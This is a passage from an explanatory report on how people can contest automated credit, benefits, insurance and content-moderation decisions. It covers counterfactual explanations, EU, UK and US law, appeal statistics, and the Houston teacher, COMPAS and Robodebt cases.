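Counterfactuals are least useful for finding errors in data or arithmetic. Aisha applies for a mortgage, and the bank refuses her because it has her debt-to-income ratio wrong. If the bank told her that a ratio below some figure would have been enough, she could calculate that hers is already lower and notice the error. But the bank might just as easily give her a counterfactual about her savings. It could find the error much more reliably by showing her its record and asking whether it is correct.

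### Letting her ask the questions

Since no single counterfactual suits every complaint, Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. Behm could then have tested both the personality score and his race, and the employer could not have steered him towards a harmless answer.

The number of queries has to be limited because enough answers would let somebody reconstruct the model or infer private information about the people in its training data, and might also help people game it. A person with 20 queries can't check 1,023 combinations, so she has to decide whether to test her strongest suspicions or spread her queries across different kinds of error. Either way, finding no errors proves very little.

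A person contesting a decision may also not know what to ask. Huang and Grote compare her to a patient with an unexplained headache, who knows her own habits but not which of them matter. A doctor knows what to ask, and Huang and Grote suggest, as Vredenburgh does, that a case worker could do the same for her. They leave open how much an institution should have to spend on this.

### How a decision maker can choose its explanation

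An applicant who cannot query the model depends on what the lender tells her. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (Hinns, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) studies how a lender could exploit this without saying anything false. In its opening example, Bob truthfully tells Alice that she would have got a loan if she had earned €10,000 more and worked for two more years. He does not tell her that she would also have got it if she had been a man.

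An explanation is cherry-picked if another one ranks higher by the provider's own standard. Bob had said he preferred explanations with fewer changes, so he should have mentioned Alice's sex. But he could have avoided this charge by choosing his standard after seeing the possible explanations. Suppose a woman of 30 earns €25,000 in a temporary job. She would have got the loan as a man earning €28,000, which is two changes. She would also have got it with €26,000, a permanent job and one more year of age, which is three changes. The first explanation ranks higher if fewer changes are better, but the second ranks higher on a common measure of distance. Bob can therefore give the second, which doesn't mention her sex, and say that he always uses distance.

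Hinns and colleagues tested whether an auditor could detect a provider that secretly avoided any explanation involving sex, relationship or marital status. They used census records that researchers often use to predict income. When the provider claimed to choose the explanation closest to each person's data, an auditor who could rerun the whole procedure found better ones that it had passed over. When it claimed to choose the explanation with the fewest changes, the first 10 all looked consistent with that claim, and only 8 of the first 100 revealed the deception. An applicant can't make either check, because they have only one explanation and can't rerun the procedure.

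Statistics on the quality of explanations did not help much in detecting cherry-picking either, because the software searches partly at random, and this randomness often had a larger effect than the cherry-picking. In 25 of 100 matched comparisons, the explanations that avoided the sensitive features involved fewer changes, on average, than the unrestricted ones. Even an auditor who reproduces an explanation exactly cannot rule out that the provider tried other settings and threw away the results. Hinns and colleagues conclude that fixing the procedure in advance, including the random numbers, is better than looking for manipulation afterwards.

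A dishonest provider can also go beyond selection. Hinns and colleagues review earlier experiments on *fairwashing*, in which researchers built a simple stand-in that closely imitated a model's decisions but looked fairer than the model was. Other researchers manipulated the explanations from LIME and from SHAP, which divides a score among the features behind it. Both methods test a model on artificial data that often don't resemble any real person, so the researchers could build a model that discriminated against real people while its explanations appeared unbiased.

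An explanation given honestly can also mislead people. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 32-year-old whose bank tells her that she needs $14,000 in her account instead of $4,000. She saves for two years and applies again, assuming that being 34 won't matter and that having more than $14,000 can't hurt. Both assumptions may be false for a complex model, and she has no way to check.

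Their remedy is an *explanation card*, on which the provider states how far the explanation holds. One of their examples tells an applicant to save 100 marks. It adds that the advice also holds for any larger amount, provided the applicant doesn't open a current account, and that changing jobs may alter the result. This makes the provider responsible for explaining what the explanation means. It would also help with an appeal, because an applicant who met the stated conditions and was refused again could cite the card as evidence against the lender. The applicant would still need somebody with access to the model to check that the card was true.

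Even a true and complete explanation of a decision may not justify it. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a lender that refuses someone because of age. That explains the refusal, but the lender still has to show that its policy allows this use of age, perhaps because the loan would run past the applicant's retirement. The paper also lists grounds for appeal that require no knowledge of the model, such as the lender's approval of somebody with the same relevant characteristics.

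| Error | Evidence that reveals it | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| The lender's record about her is wrong | The record, her own documents and a new score from the same version of the model | Reversal, if the corrected data change the decision |
| The model ignored an important fact | Documents that prove the fact | Reversal, if a reviewer agrees that it moves her past the threshold |
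| A general pattern does not fit her | A counterfactual that identifies the pattern, and evidence that she is an exception | Review, and reversal if the exception is strong enough |
| A forbidden trait affected the decision | A query that changes only that trait, or a combination of such traits | Review, and often reversal |
| The decision depended on an arbitrary choice of model | The split among equally good models, with the range of their scores | Review |
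| The model behaves strangely near her case | A counterfactual, LIME or Anchors result that conflicts with a sound rule about lending | Review |
| The lender treated similar people differently | The decision about a comparable applicant | Review, and reversal if the lender can't explain the difference |
| The lender broke its own rules | The rules, the recorded inputs and the version of the model in use at the time | Reversal, if following the rules would have changed the decision |
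| All comparable models share a fault | Her own records, if the fault shows up in them; comparing the models reveals nothing | Review of her case and of others like it |

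## What the law says about consent and contestation

The lender, the vendor or a credit agency holds most of the evidence that could reverse the applicant's refusal. She can use it only if they have to hand it over, and it helps her little unless someone at the lender has to read her appeal. Her rights depend heavily on where she lives. An applicant in the European Union can demand an explanation and contest the refusal, while one in the United States gets a short list of reasons and usually has no right to have the decision reviewed.

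### The EU's rule on automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Article 22(1) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based *solely* on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. One example in the law's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

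Although the article speaks of a right, she does not have to claim it. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), ruled on this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case. It held that Article 22(1) is a prohibition in principle, so a company can break it even if nobody complains. There are three exceptions:

- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person;
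- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards;
- the person has given her explicit consent.

If a company relies on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) requires it to let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. The CJEU held that a law authorising automated decisions must provide at least the same three safeguards.

An applicant who consents to the lender's use of the model keeps her right to contest the result. A lender that relies on the contract exception must also offer a way to contest its decisions, but it does not need explicit consent. European lawmakers have in effect made contestation compulsory, while consent is one of several options.

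Lenders have good reason to rely on the contract exception rather than on consent. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, and a person can withdraw it at any time. A lender that refuses to consider anybody who won't be scored will struggle to show that its applicants agreed freely. A benefits agency has an even weaker case for relying on consent, since the GDPR's preamble warns against doing so where power is clearly imbalanced, particularly with a public authority. This resembles the moral argument that a signature means little when the person had no real alternative.

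The contract exception covers only automated decisions that are "necessary". European regulators have read this strictly, so a decision doesn't qualify if a less intrusive method would work as well. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing this requirement as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, a fully automated decision could count as necessary even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. *The Digital Omnibus and the stability of Europe's data governance framework* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) argues that the package recalibrates fundamental safeguards under the name of simplification.

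The change had not become law by the start of December 2026, so the original Article 22 was still in force. The member states' governments, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, discussed a compromise text in February 2026, and EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the changes to Article 22. The Council approved its negotiating position on 21 October. A summary by the Society for Computers & Law, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, lists many amendments to the GDPR but none to Article 22. The European Parliament had not yet adopted a position, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, and the two institutions have to agree before the law can change.

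### When the score is the decision

A lender might try to avoid Article 22 by having a loan officer give the final approval, and a credit agency might try to avoid it by arguing that it only supplies a score. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, took the second approach in a case brought by a woman known as OQ, who was refused a loan after SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were incorrect. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but would not disclose the factors or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

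The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's final step counted as the decision, the agency would have no duty to explain its score, and the bank would have to explain a score it generally knew very little about.

That describes the applicant's problem well, but the judgment may not apply to the vendor in her case. SCHUFA held the data, calculated the scores and sold them. If a vendor licenses a model that the lender runs on its own computers, the vendor has not calculated anything about her, so only the lender would have to answer under Article 22. The judgment also leaves open how strongly a lender must rely on a score. The answer is easy for a bank that refuses nearly everyone below a cut-off, but harder for one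 that treats the score as a third of its overall assessment.

### The right to an explanation, and what happens to trade secrets

Article 15 of the GDPR entitles a person to a copy of her data and, where a company makes automated decisions about her, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation, until the CJEU settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

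A mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a contract worth €10 a month because an automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. The assessor, now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. Although the operator had refused her, the information the assessor sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the assessor had not properly explained the assessment. The assessor sent nothing further, and the city authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already done enough.

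The CJEU held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. This right exists mainly so that people can contest automated decisions. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step is an adequate explanation, because most people could not understand it. But a company cannot plead that its model is too complex to explain. If the scores it disclosed differed from the one it used, it has to explain the difference.

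The Court added that it may be enough to tell a person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. Lenders can cherry-pick counterfactual explanations like this. The words "actually applied" rule out an invented explanation but do much less to prevent a carefully chosen one. A court could still hold that an explanation isn't meaningful if it hides the main reason.

Companies often refuse to explain a score because they regard the method as a trade secret. The Court still allows that defence, but a company that wants to withhold information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria had a rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

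This is roughly what Lazar suggested: decision makers could explain their systems in confidence to the public's representatives. It protects the applicant against a bluff, because someone independent will read the secret, but she may still have to argue her appeal without reading it herself. The right is also slow to take effect. The CJEU ruled more than five years after CK had won in Austria, and the case then had to return to the court in Vienna.

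### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the danger they pose, contains a further right to an explanation, which can apply even when a human makes the decision. Article 86 of the Act covers decisions that an organisation takes on the basis of output from most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, such as those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

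Suppose a caseworker at a benefits agency reads a risk score, considers it and stops a claimant's payments. Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply, because the caseworker made the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act could apply, but it would give the claimant a right to an explanation, not a right to contest the decision. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must at least enable people to challenge decisions effectively. Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so it adds less for borrowers than for benefit claimants.

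It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. Under the Act's original timetable, it applies from 2 August 2026. A separate part of the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July without changing Article 86 or that date. It postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III, which now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027. But those sections contain the rule that classifies a system as high-risk and the vendor's duty to tell the lender how the system works.

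The amended Article 111(2) is a second obstacle. The Act covers a high-risk system that was in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A lender can therefore argue that it doesn't have to give anyone an Article 86 explanation of a model it was already using in 2026. The applicant could reply that lawmakers postponed other articles by name but not Article 86. That is a reasonable argument about when Article 86 takes effect, but it doesn't address the exemption for older systems.

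According to the European Parliament and Council's preamble, the exemption covers a type and model of system, so a vendor that sold one copy before the deadline can sell identical copies to new lenders afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 despite the exemption.

### One complaint from beginning to end

Suppose the applicant lives in an EU country, asks for €8,000 and is refused in December 2026. Her best starting point is the EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, 2023/2225, which required national rules to apply from 20 November 2026. Under Article 18, the lender must tell her if the refusal was based on automated processing, and that she can have a person assess her case. She can ask for an explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, then give her own view and request a review. She has these rights whenever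 the assessment *involves* automated processing, even if a loan officer makes the final decision.

She writes to the lender because it decides how and why to use her data. Along with the explanation and the review, she asks for a copy of her data under Article 15 of the GDPR. The lender normally has a month to reply, or up to three months if the request is complex. If the lender relied heavily on a credit agency's score, she can send the agency the same request.

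The copy lists her monthly rent as gambling, so she sends her tenancy agreement and demands a correction. Suppose the lender corrects the entry but refuses her again because her pay is irregular, and claims that the weight given to irregular pay is the vendor's trade secret. She can complain free of charge to the national data protection authority, which can obtain whatever information it needs from the lender. If the authority rejects her complaint, a court can review that rejection in full. She can also sue the lender directly, and claim compensation if a breach of the GDPR caused her damage.

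But the lender does not have to give her the loan. The reviewer is normally one of the lender's own employees, so the review falls short of the impartial forum in Pettit's account, and neither law specifies how strong her evidence must be before the reviewer should reverse the refusal. She can argue that the 10% threshold does not account for her losses, but the lender may hear her argument and keep the threshold. Even if she wins, she would have to begin again at any other lender that uses the same model.

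She also has no clear right to some of the most useful evidence. The lender does not have to train 100 alternative models to see how many would have approved her, or publish its error rate for people with irregular pay. The court's expert in CK's case thought CK should receive a list of other scores from the six months before and after her own, so that she could check the company's account. The CJEU left an authority or court to decide how much of such material a person may see.

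The Court also did not give people a right to test a model with a series of "what if" questions. An applicant might try to get the same information by changing one detail at a time and repeatedly requesting her data. The Council's draft would make that riskier because, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026), companies could treat a request as excessive if they can demonstrate "an abusive intention", for example where somebody sends many similar requests solely to cause harm. Honest testing should not count as abusive, but the applicant might have to prove that hers was honest.

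### Britain and the United States

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but in February 2026 the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22, which covered automated decisions, with four new articles, 22A to 22D. A British lender can now make a fully automated decision on almost any lawful ground, including its own legitimate interests. It no longer needs the applicant's explicit consent, or proof that automation is necessary for the contract, unless the decision uses sensitive data such as her health or ethnicity. It must still tell her about the decision, let her make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention if she asks for it.

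This comes close to replacing consent with contestation. Whether the applicant has lost much depends on how good the review is, and the Act has no detailed test for that. The Act is clearer that a decision counts as automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A* requires anyone judging this to consider how far the decision relies on profiling. It would be hard to show that a loan officer who sees only a number and a recommendation is meaningfully involved.

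In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, generally give a lender 30 days to tell an applicant what it has decided. If it refuses her, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The reasons must be factors that the lender actually used, and it can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. But it doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against her, so it may cite "length of residence" without adding that hers was too short.

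If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles her to a free copy and lets her dispute its contents. The credit bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, and must correct or delete anything it finds to be wrong or can't verify. But neither statute gives her a general right to have a person reconsider the refusal. The *Mathews* test does not apply to private lenders, because constitutional due process restrains only governments.

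Some states go further, including California, whose privacy regulator has issued rules on automated decisions about lending, housing, jobs, education and health care. Businesses already using such systems have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must notify people before using a system, explain its decisions on request and let people opt out. However, a business can refuse the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer with authority to overturn the decision. The rules thus explicitly allow businesses to offer a right to contest in place of something like consent. They will have little effect for most loan applicants, because California's privacy statute exempts data that federal financial privacy law already covers.

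Colorado passed an AI law in 2024, postponed it, and in May 2026, before it had taken effect, repealed and replaced it with a much narrower one. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires notice, an explanation after an unfavourable decision, a chance to correct wrong data and an opportunity for human review. Lawmakers dropped the original duties to assess high-risk systems in advance and to take reasonable care against discrimination. People in Colorado will therefore have rights they can use after a decision, but less protection before it.

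### Four forms of a right to contest

These laws use similar words for very different things. In 2021, the legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban published the first long study of the right to contest AI decisions. They compare such rights by whether the law sets out the procedure in detailed rules or leaves it to a general standard, and by whether it also includes a substantive right that determines who ought to win.

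Kaminski and Urban studied the GDPR, American copyright and credit card disputes, and the EU's "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to remove certain results about them. The table classifies the other laws by the same two features.

| | Procedure left mostly open | Procedure set out in steps |
|---|---|---|
| **No rule on who should win** | GDPR Article 22(3); UK Articles 22A to 22D; review under the Consumer Credit Directive | US copyright takedown notices; in part, California's human appeal |
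| **A rule on who should win** | The right to be forgotten | US credit card disputes; US credit report disputes |

The procedure for disputing a credit card bill shows how detailed a right to contest can be. A cardholder who finds an error on her bill has 60 days to report it in writing. The card company must acknowledge her letter within 30 days and settle the dispute within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. It cannot try to collect the disputed amount in the meantime, so she doesn't lose the money while she waits. The law also lists what counts as an error, such as a charge for goods that never arrived. She doesn't need to understand the company's computers to report one.

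By comparison, Article 22(3) requires a lender to let people contest its decisions but leaves nearly everything else to the lender. Kaminski and Urban observed that regulators had not given meaningful guidance on what the right requires. Lawmakers could fix much of this without settling any philosophical question. They could set a deadline, require a reviewer who took no part in the original decision, and make the lender give that reviewer the applicant's full file.

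It is hard to write a rule for who should win when an applicant contests a loan refusal, because nobody can check whether she would have repaid. In other disputes the facts can be checked, such as whether goods arrived or whether a debt on someone's record belongs to another person. This helps to explain why the applicant's strongest rights concern the data rather than the prediction. Lawmakers could still write a narrower rule, such as requiring a lender to reverse any refusal that its own model would not have produced from correct data.

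### Risks that somebody could have foreseen

The rules above apply after a company has chosen its system, but Article 35 of the GDPR applies beforehand. A company that plans to make significant decisions through systematic automated profiling must first assess the risks to people's rights. If the assessment shows a high risk that the company can't reduce, it must consult the data protection authority.

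Article 9 of the AI Act will require vendors of high-risk systems to identify and analyse the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights. Lenders will have to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use AI to evaluate creditworthiness, and public bodies will have to do the same before they first use most types of Annex III system. Both duties start in December 2027 for Annex III systems, subject to the exemption for older systems.

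Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the Act's definition of risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A vendor with no data on delivery riders has no measured probability of harm, so it would have to estimate one or run a test. The Act requires testing before a high-risk system goes on the market, which should turn some uncertainty into risk, but it does not set an error rate above which a vendor must abandon the product.

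An applicant may never learn that the figure was a guess. The GDPR does not oblige a lender to publish its assessment, and the AI Act requires the vendor to give information about accuracy to the lender, not the applicant. Her best argument for being told is probably under the Consumer Credit Directive, because an explanation of the "risks involved" in the processing seems incomplete if it omits that nobody has measured the error rate for people like her. It is still unclear how courts will read those words. A lender that relies on her explicit consent has another reason to tell her, because the GDPR requires consent to be informed.

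If nobody could reasonably have foreseen a fault, the law mostly deals with it after it appears. Vendors of high-risk systems will have to collect data on how their products perform in use and correct the problems they find. How well this works depends on whether lenders pass complaints back to vendors. Suppose one tenant proves in an appeal that a change in transaction codes made her rent look like gambling. Article 22 of the GDPR entitles her to contest her own refusal but does not directly help other tenants. Article 5, however, requires a company to keep personal data accurate even if the person concerned has not complained. Once the lender knows that the codes are wrong, it has to correct the other tenants' records too, although Article 22 does not oblige it to reconsider loan refusals they did not contest.

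## What happens when people contest decisions

Lenders publish very little about how often refused borrowers appeal or how often they win. Regulators make American health insurers and European social media platforms report such figures, so the best evidence comes from those two fields. In both, most people accept an unfavourable decision, and a large share of those who object get it reversed.

### Appeals against insurers and platforms

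Medicare Advantage is the privately run form of US public health insurance for older and disabled people. Its insurers must approve many treatments before they will cover them, a requirement called *prior authorisation*. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) shows that insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests in 2024. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, and insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the ones they reconsidered.

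The newest reversal rate, reported for 2025 in KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), is lower, at 67%. It covers only non-urgent requests to six large insurers and may combine several levels of appeal, so it doesn't show that appeals have become harder to win. The rate was 47% in Medicaid plans, which serve people on low incomes, and 43% in plans people buy on the federal insurance marketplace. In Medicare Advantage, any refusal that an insurer upholds goes automatically to an independent reviewer. The government's inspector general for health has suggested that this makes insurers check their refusals more carefully on appeal, which would raise the reversal rate.

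It is unclear how many of these refusals came from software. According to MACPAC's *Automation in Medicaid Prior Authorization* (2026), health plans have begun to use automated tools in parts of the process, including the decision itself. Medicare rules require a health professional to review refusals made on medical grounds, but insurers don't have to report how far that person relied on software's recommendation. A bill before Congress would make them report how many requests they approve or refuse using technology such as AI.

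The figures for social media are much larger. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to give reasons when they remove a post or suspend an account, and to consider complaints for free. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users appealed 165 million decisions in two years and platforms reversed 30% of them. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, calculates a reversal rate of 39.1% for the second half of 2025, based on 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. TikTok reversed 46.2% and YouTube 9.6%.

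Platforms' reports of how much they automate are unreliable. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* contains 3.8 billion decisions from a recent six-month period, and platforms labelled 43% of them fully automated. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found that X had labelled almost all its decisions as manual although it made them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram had labelled none as fully automated, although their own reports described extensive automation. According to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025), Facebook removed 23.8 million posts and other items in the EU in the first half of 2025, 19.3 million of them (81%) automatically. Users filed 2.25 million complaints about removals, and Facebook restored 786,034 items, about 35% of the number of complaints.

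### What a reversal rate leaves unknown

Suppose a lender refuses 100,000 applicants, 10% of them appeal, and the lender reverses 80% of the contested refusals. Assume that every reversal corrected an error and every refusal upheld was right. Then 8,000 of the 10,000 contested refusals were wrong. Nobody has reviewed the other 90,000, which might all be right or all be wrong, so the total number of wrong refusals is between 8,000 and 98,000.

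In general, if a lender makes *N* refusals, applicants contest a share *a* of them, and the lender reverses a share *r* of those, then

*N* × *a* × *r* ≤ wrongful refusals ≤ *N* × (*a* × *r* + 1 − *a*).

The gap between the two limits is *N* × (1 − *a*), which doesn't depend on *r*. If the lender reversed only 20% of the contested refusals, the limits would be 2,000 and 92,000, still 90,000 apart. The lender can narrow the range only if more people appeal or it gets some other kind of evidence.

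For Medicare Advantage in 2024, the same calculation gives an error rate for refusals of between 9% and 98%. For Facebook's removals it gives roughly 3% to 94%, although some complaints were about removals from earlier periods. Even a very high reversal rate doesn't help much in estimating the overall error rate. According to RISE's *OIG puts new numbers on Medicare Advantage prior authorization*, the inspector general found that insurers had reversed 95% of the refusals of skilled nursing care that patients appealed. That could be because nearly all such refusals are wrong, or because only patients with overwhelming cases appeal.

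Both assumptions behind the calculation are also doubtful. As KFF points out, an insurer may reverse a refusal because the doctor left out a document the first time. The patient was entitled to the treatment, but the insurer's first decision was reasonable given the papers it had. A company's own reviewer may uphold a refusal that was wrong. Without these assumptions, the results of appeals alone are compatible with any error rate from zero to 100%.

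A reversal by one of the independent bodies that hear disputes under the DSA can mean little. These bodies decided 7,770 disputes in the second half of 2025, and 85.5% of the decisions went against the platform. One of them, Appeals Centre Europe, covers six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes* explains that the centre sometimes rules for the user because the platform never sent it the disputed content. Appeals Centre Europe says that platforms are unable or unwilling to provide that content in the vast majority of disputes about suspended accounts. When a user wins by default, no one has checked whether the platform was right. She may also not get her account back, because the rulings are not binding. Courthouse News reported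 that by August 2025 TikTok had carried out only about half of the rulings against it.

### Checking a random sample

The inspector general estimated the error rate directly by reviewing a random sample of 250 prior authorisation refusals that 15 large insurers issued in one week of June 2019. AHA's *OIG Medicare Advantage coverage denials raise health care access concerns* (2022) reports that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. A sample of that size could easily be off by four percentage points, but a range of 9% to 17% is far more informative than anything the appeals could show.

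The sample also gives a rough idea of how many errors appeals correct. In 2019, patients and doctors appealed 7.5% of refusals and won a little over 80% of the time, so insurers reversed about 6% of all refusals. If 13% of refusals were wrong, appeals corrected at most about half of the errors, and fewer if some reversals only made up for missing documents.

One of Meta's two measures of its own mistakes is its *automation overturn rate*, the share of automated actions that it later reverses. The rate was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram in the EU in early 2025. Meta concedes that some of the posts it restores were not removed by mistake, and that it never restores some posts that were. For Facebook posts, the rate ranged by language from 5.9% for Slovenian to 24.7% for Maltese. The Maltese rate may be higher because Facebook's software is much worse at Maltese, or because people who write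 in Maltese complain more often.

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) introduced another measure, *enforcement precision*, which is the share of removals that were correct. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put it at about 91% for Facebook worldwide, so about 9% of removals were mistakes under Meta's own rules. At that rate, about 2.1 million of the 23.8 million EU removals would have been mistakes, but Facebook restored fewer than 0.8 million items after complaints. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different places and periods, but like the Medicare sample, it suggests that many errors go uncorrected even where appealing is free and the company often reverses its decisions.

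An error rate can also change quickly. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). A company that sampled its decisions once a year would probably have missed the increase.

### Who appeals

The table, calculated from Meta's figures for Facebook in the EU, shows how much appeals vary with the reason for the removal.

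| Reason for removal | Share automated | Complaints per 100 removals | Items restored per 100 complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 4 | 27 |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 14 | 55 |
| Cybersecurity | 91% | 3 | 94 |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21 | 12 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23 | 17 |

Users complained about 23 of every 100 removals for bullying and rarely won. They hardly ever complained about removals for cybersecurity, but when they did, Facebook nearly always restored the post. Perhaps people who post links to malware rarely complain, and the few complaints come from people whose harmless links the filter removed. Or perhaps the filter is usually wrong, and most people don't notice that a link has gone. The figures fit both explanations. In this table, Facebook restored more after complaints in the categories that software mostly handles. That may be because software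 makes more mistakes, or because nudity is easier to judge on a second look than an insult between people who know each other.

In Medicare Advantage, the share of refusals that were appealed in 2024 ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS. Patients' persistence is unlikely to explain all of that gap. Doctors can appeal on a patient's behalf, and MACPAC cites surveys in which some providers employed full-time staff just to deal with prior authorisation. A patient whose doctor has no such staff has to write the appeal herself while ill, or go without the care. *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems* (Yurrita Semperena, 2025) similarly found, in interviews about software that looks for illegal holiday rentals, that people's ability to contest an accusation depended heavily on the officials they dealt with and on help from others.

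A company can also influence who appeals. In the second half of 2025, according to Maynard, platforms imposed 1.65 million suspensions on people who kept filing "manifestly unfounded" complaints, 1.52 million of them at YouTube. Under the DSA, such a suspension means the platform temporarily stops processing the person's complaints. Some people do abuse complaint systems, but if a platform is wrong about which complaints are unfounded, its statistics may leave out the people it has wronged most often.

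An insurer that could predict who would appeal could make its published figures look even better by immediately approving those people's requests and refusing similar requests from everyone else, because hardly anyone would then appeal.

### How three faults came to light

The Houston school district began rating teachers with a company's secret statistical model in 2012. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) report in *Some Cases, Some Ground Clearing* that the district aimed to remove 85% of the teachers whom the model rated ineffective, and that it removed between 20% and 25% of them in the first three years. Teachers could see their own scores but could not check the calculation.

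The teachers' union sued because the district would not correct individual scores. An expert for the teachers testified that nobody could verify a score without the company's equations, code and assumptions. In 2017 the judge ruled that the teachers' claim that the district had violated their right to a fair procedure was strong enough to go to trial, although Rubel and colleagues describe the court as finding that the district had violated that right. The district then settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. The lawsuit never established how many scores were wrong, but it ended the dismissals by showing that nobody outside the company could check them.

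After a 2013 drive-by shooting in Wisconsin, Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges against him. A report for the judge included his scores from COMPAS, risk assessment software that rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge referred to the scores when he sent Loomis to prison, although the report included a warning that courts should not use them to decide the severity of a sentence. Loomis could see the bar charts of his scores and check the facts about himself, but he could not see how the software weighed those facts.

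The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016. It reasoned that Loomis could check the information used to produce the scores, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. It also required future reports to carry warnings about the software's limits. Nobody showed that Loomis's scores were wrong, and he could not have shown this himself, because one person's later conduct is almost no evidence of whether a probability was right.

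The best-known evidence against COMPAS came from people with access to many cases. In the same year, journalists at ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county and looked up who was charged with a new crime within two years. Among those who were not charged, COMPAS had rated 45% of black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Northpointe replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. The dispute over which kind of fairness matters has continued, but it would have done little for Loomis, who is white.

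Australia's Robodebt scheme took people's yearly income from tax records, averaged it over 26 fortnights, and compared the average with what they had reported each fortnight. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The system would average her A$13,000 over the whole year and calculate that she had failed to report A$500 in every fortnight she claimed. She would then receive a letter about a discrepancy and have to disprove the debt, often with payslips that were years old.

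Outsiders could see this fault once someone explained the averaging, and people who appealed sometimes won completely. In 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney ruled in several cases that averaged income could not prove that a debt existed. The government did not appeal, the tribunal did not publish the rulings, and the letters kept going out for more than two years. When Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court, officials recalculated it as zero, so the court had nothing left to decide. In November 2019, in a case brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that a debt based on averaging was unlawful. In a later class action, the court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

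Robodebt is the most troubling of the three cases for anyone who hopes that contestation can justify automated decisions. The Houston teachers lacked evidence, and Loomis lacked a comparison with other people. The Australians had evidence, an independent tribunal and correct rulings, but each ruling corrected only one person's debt and did not oblige anyone to fix the rule that had produced it.

### Whether reviewers correct the machine

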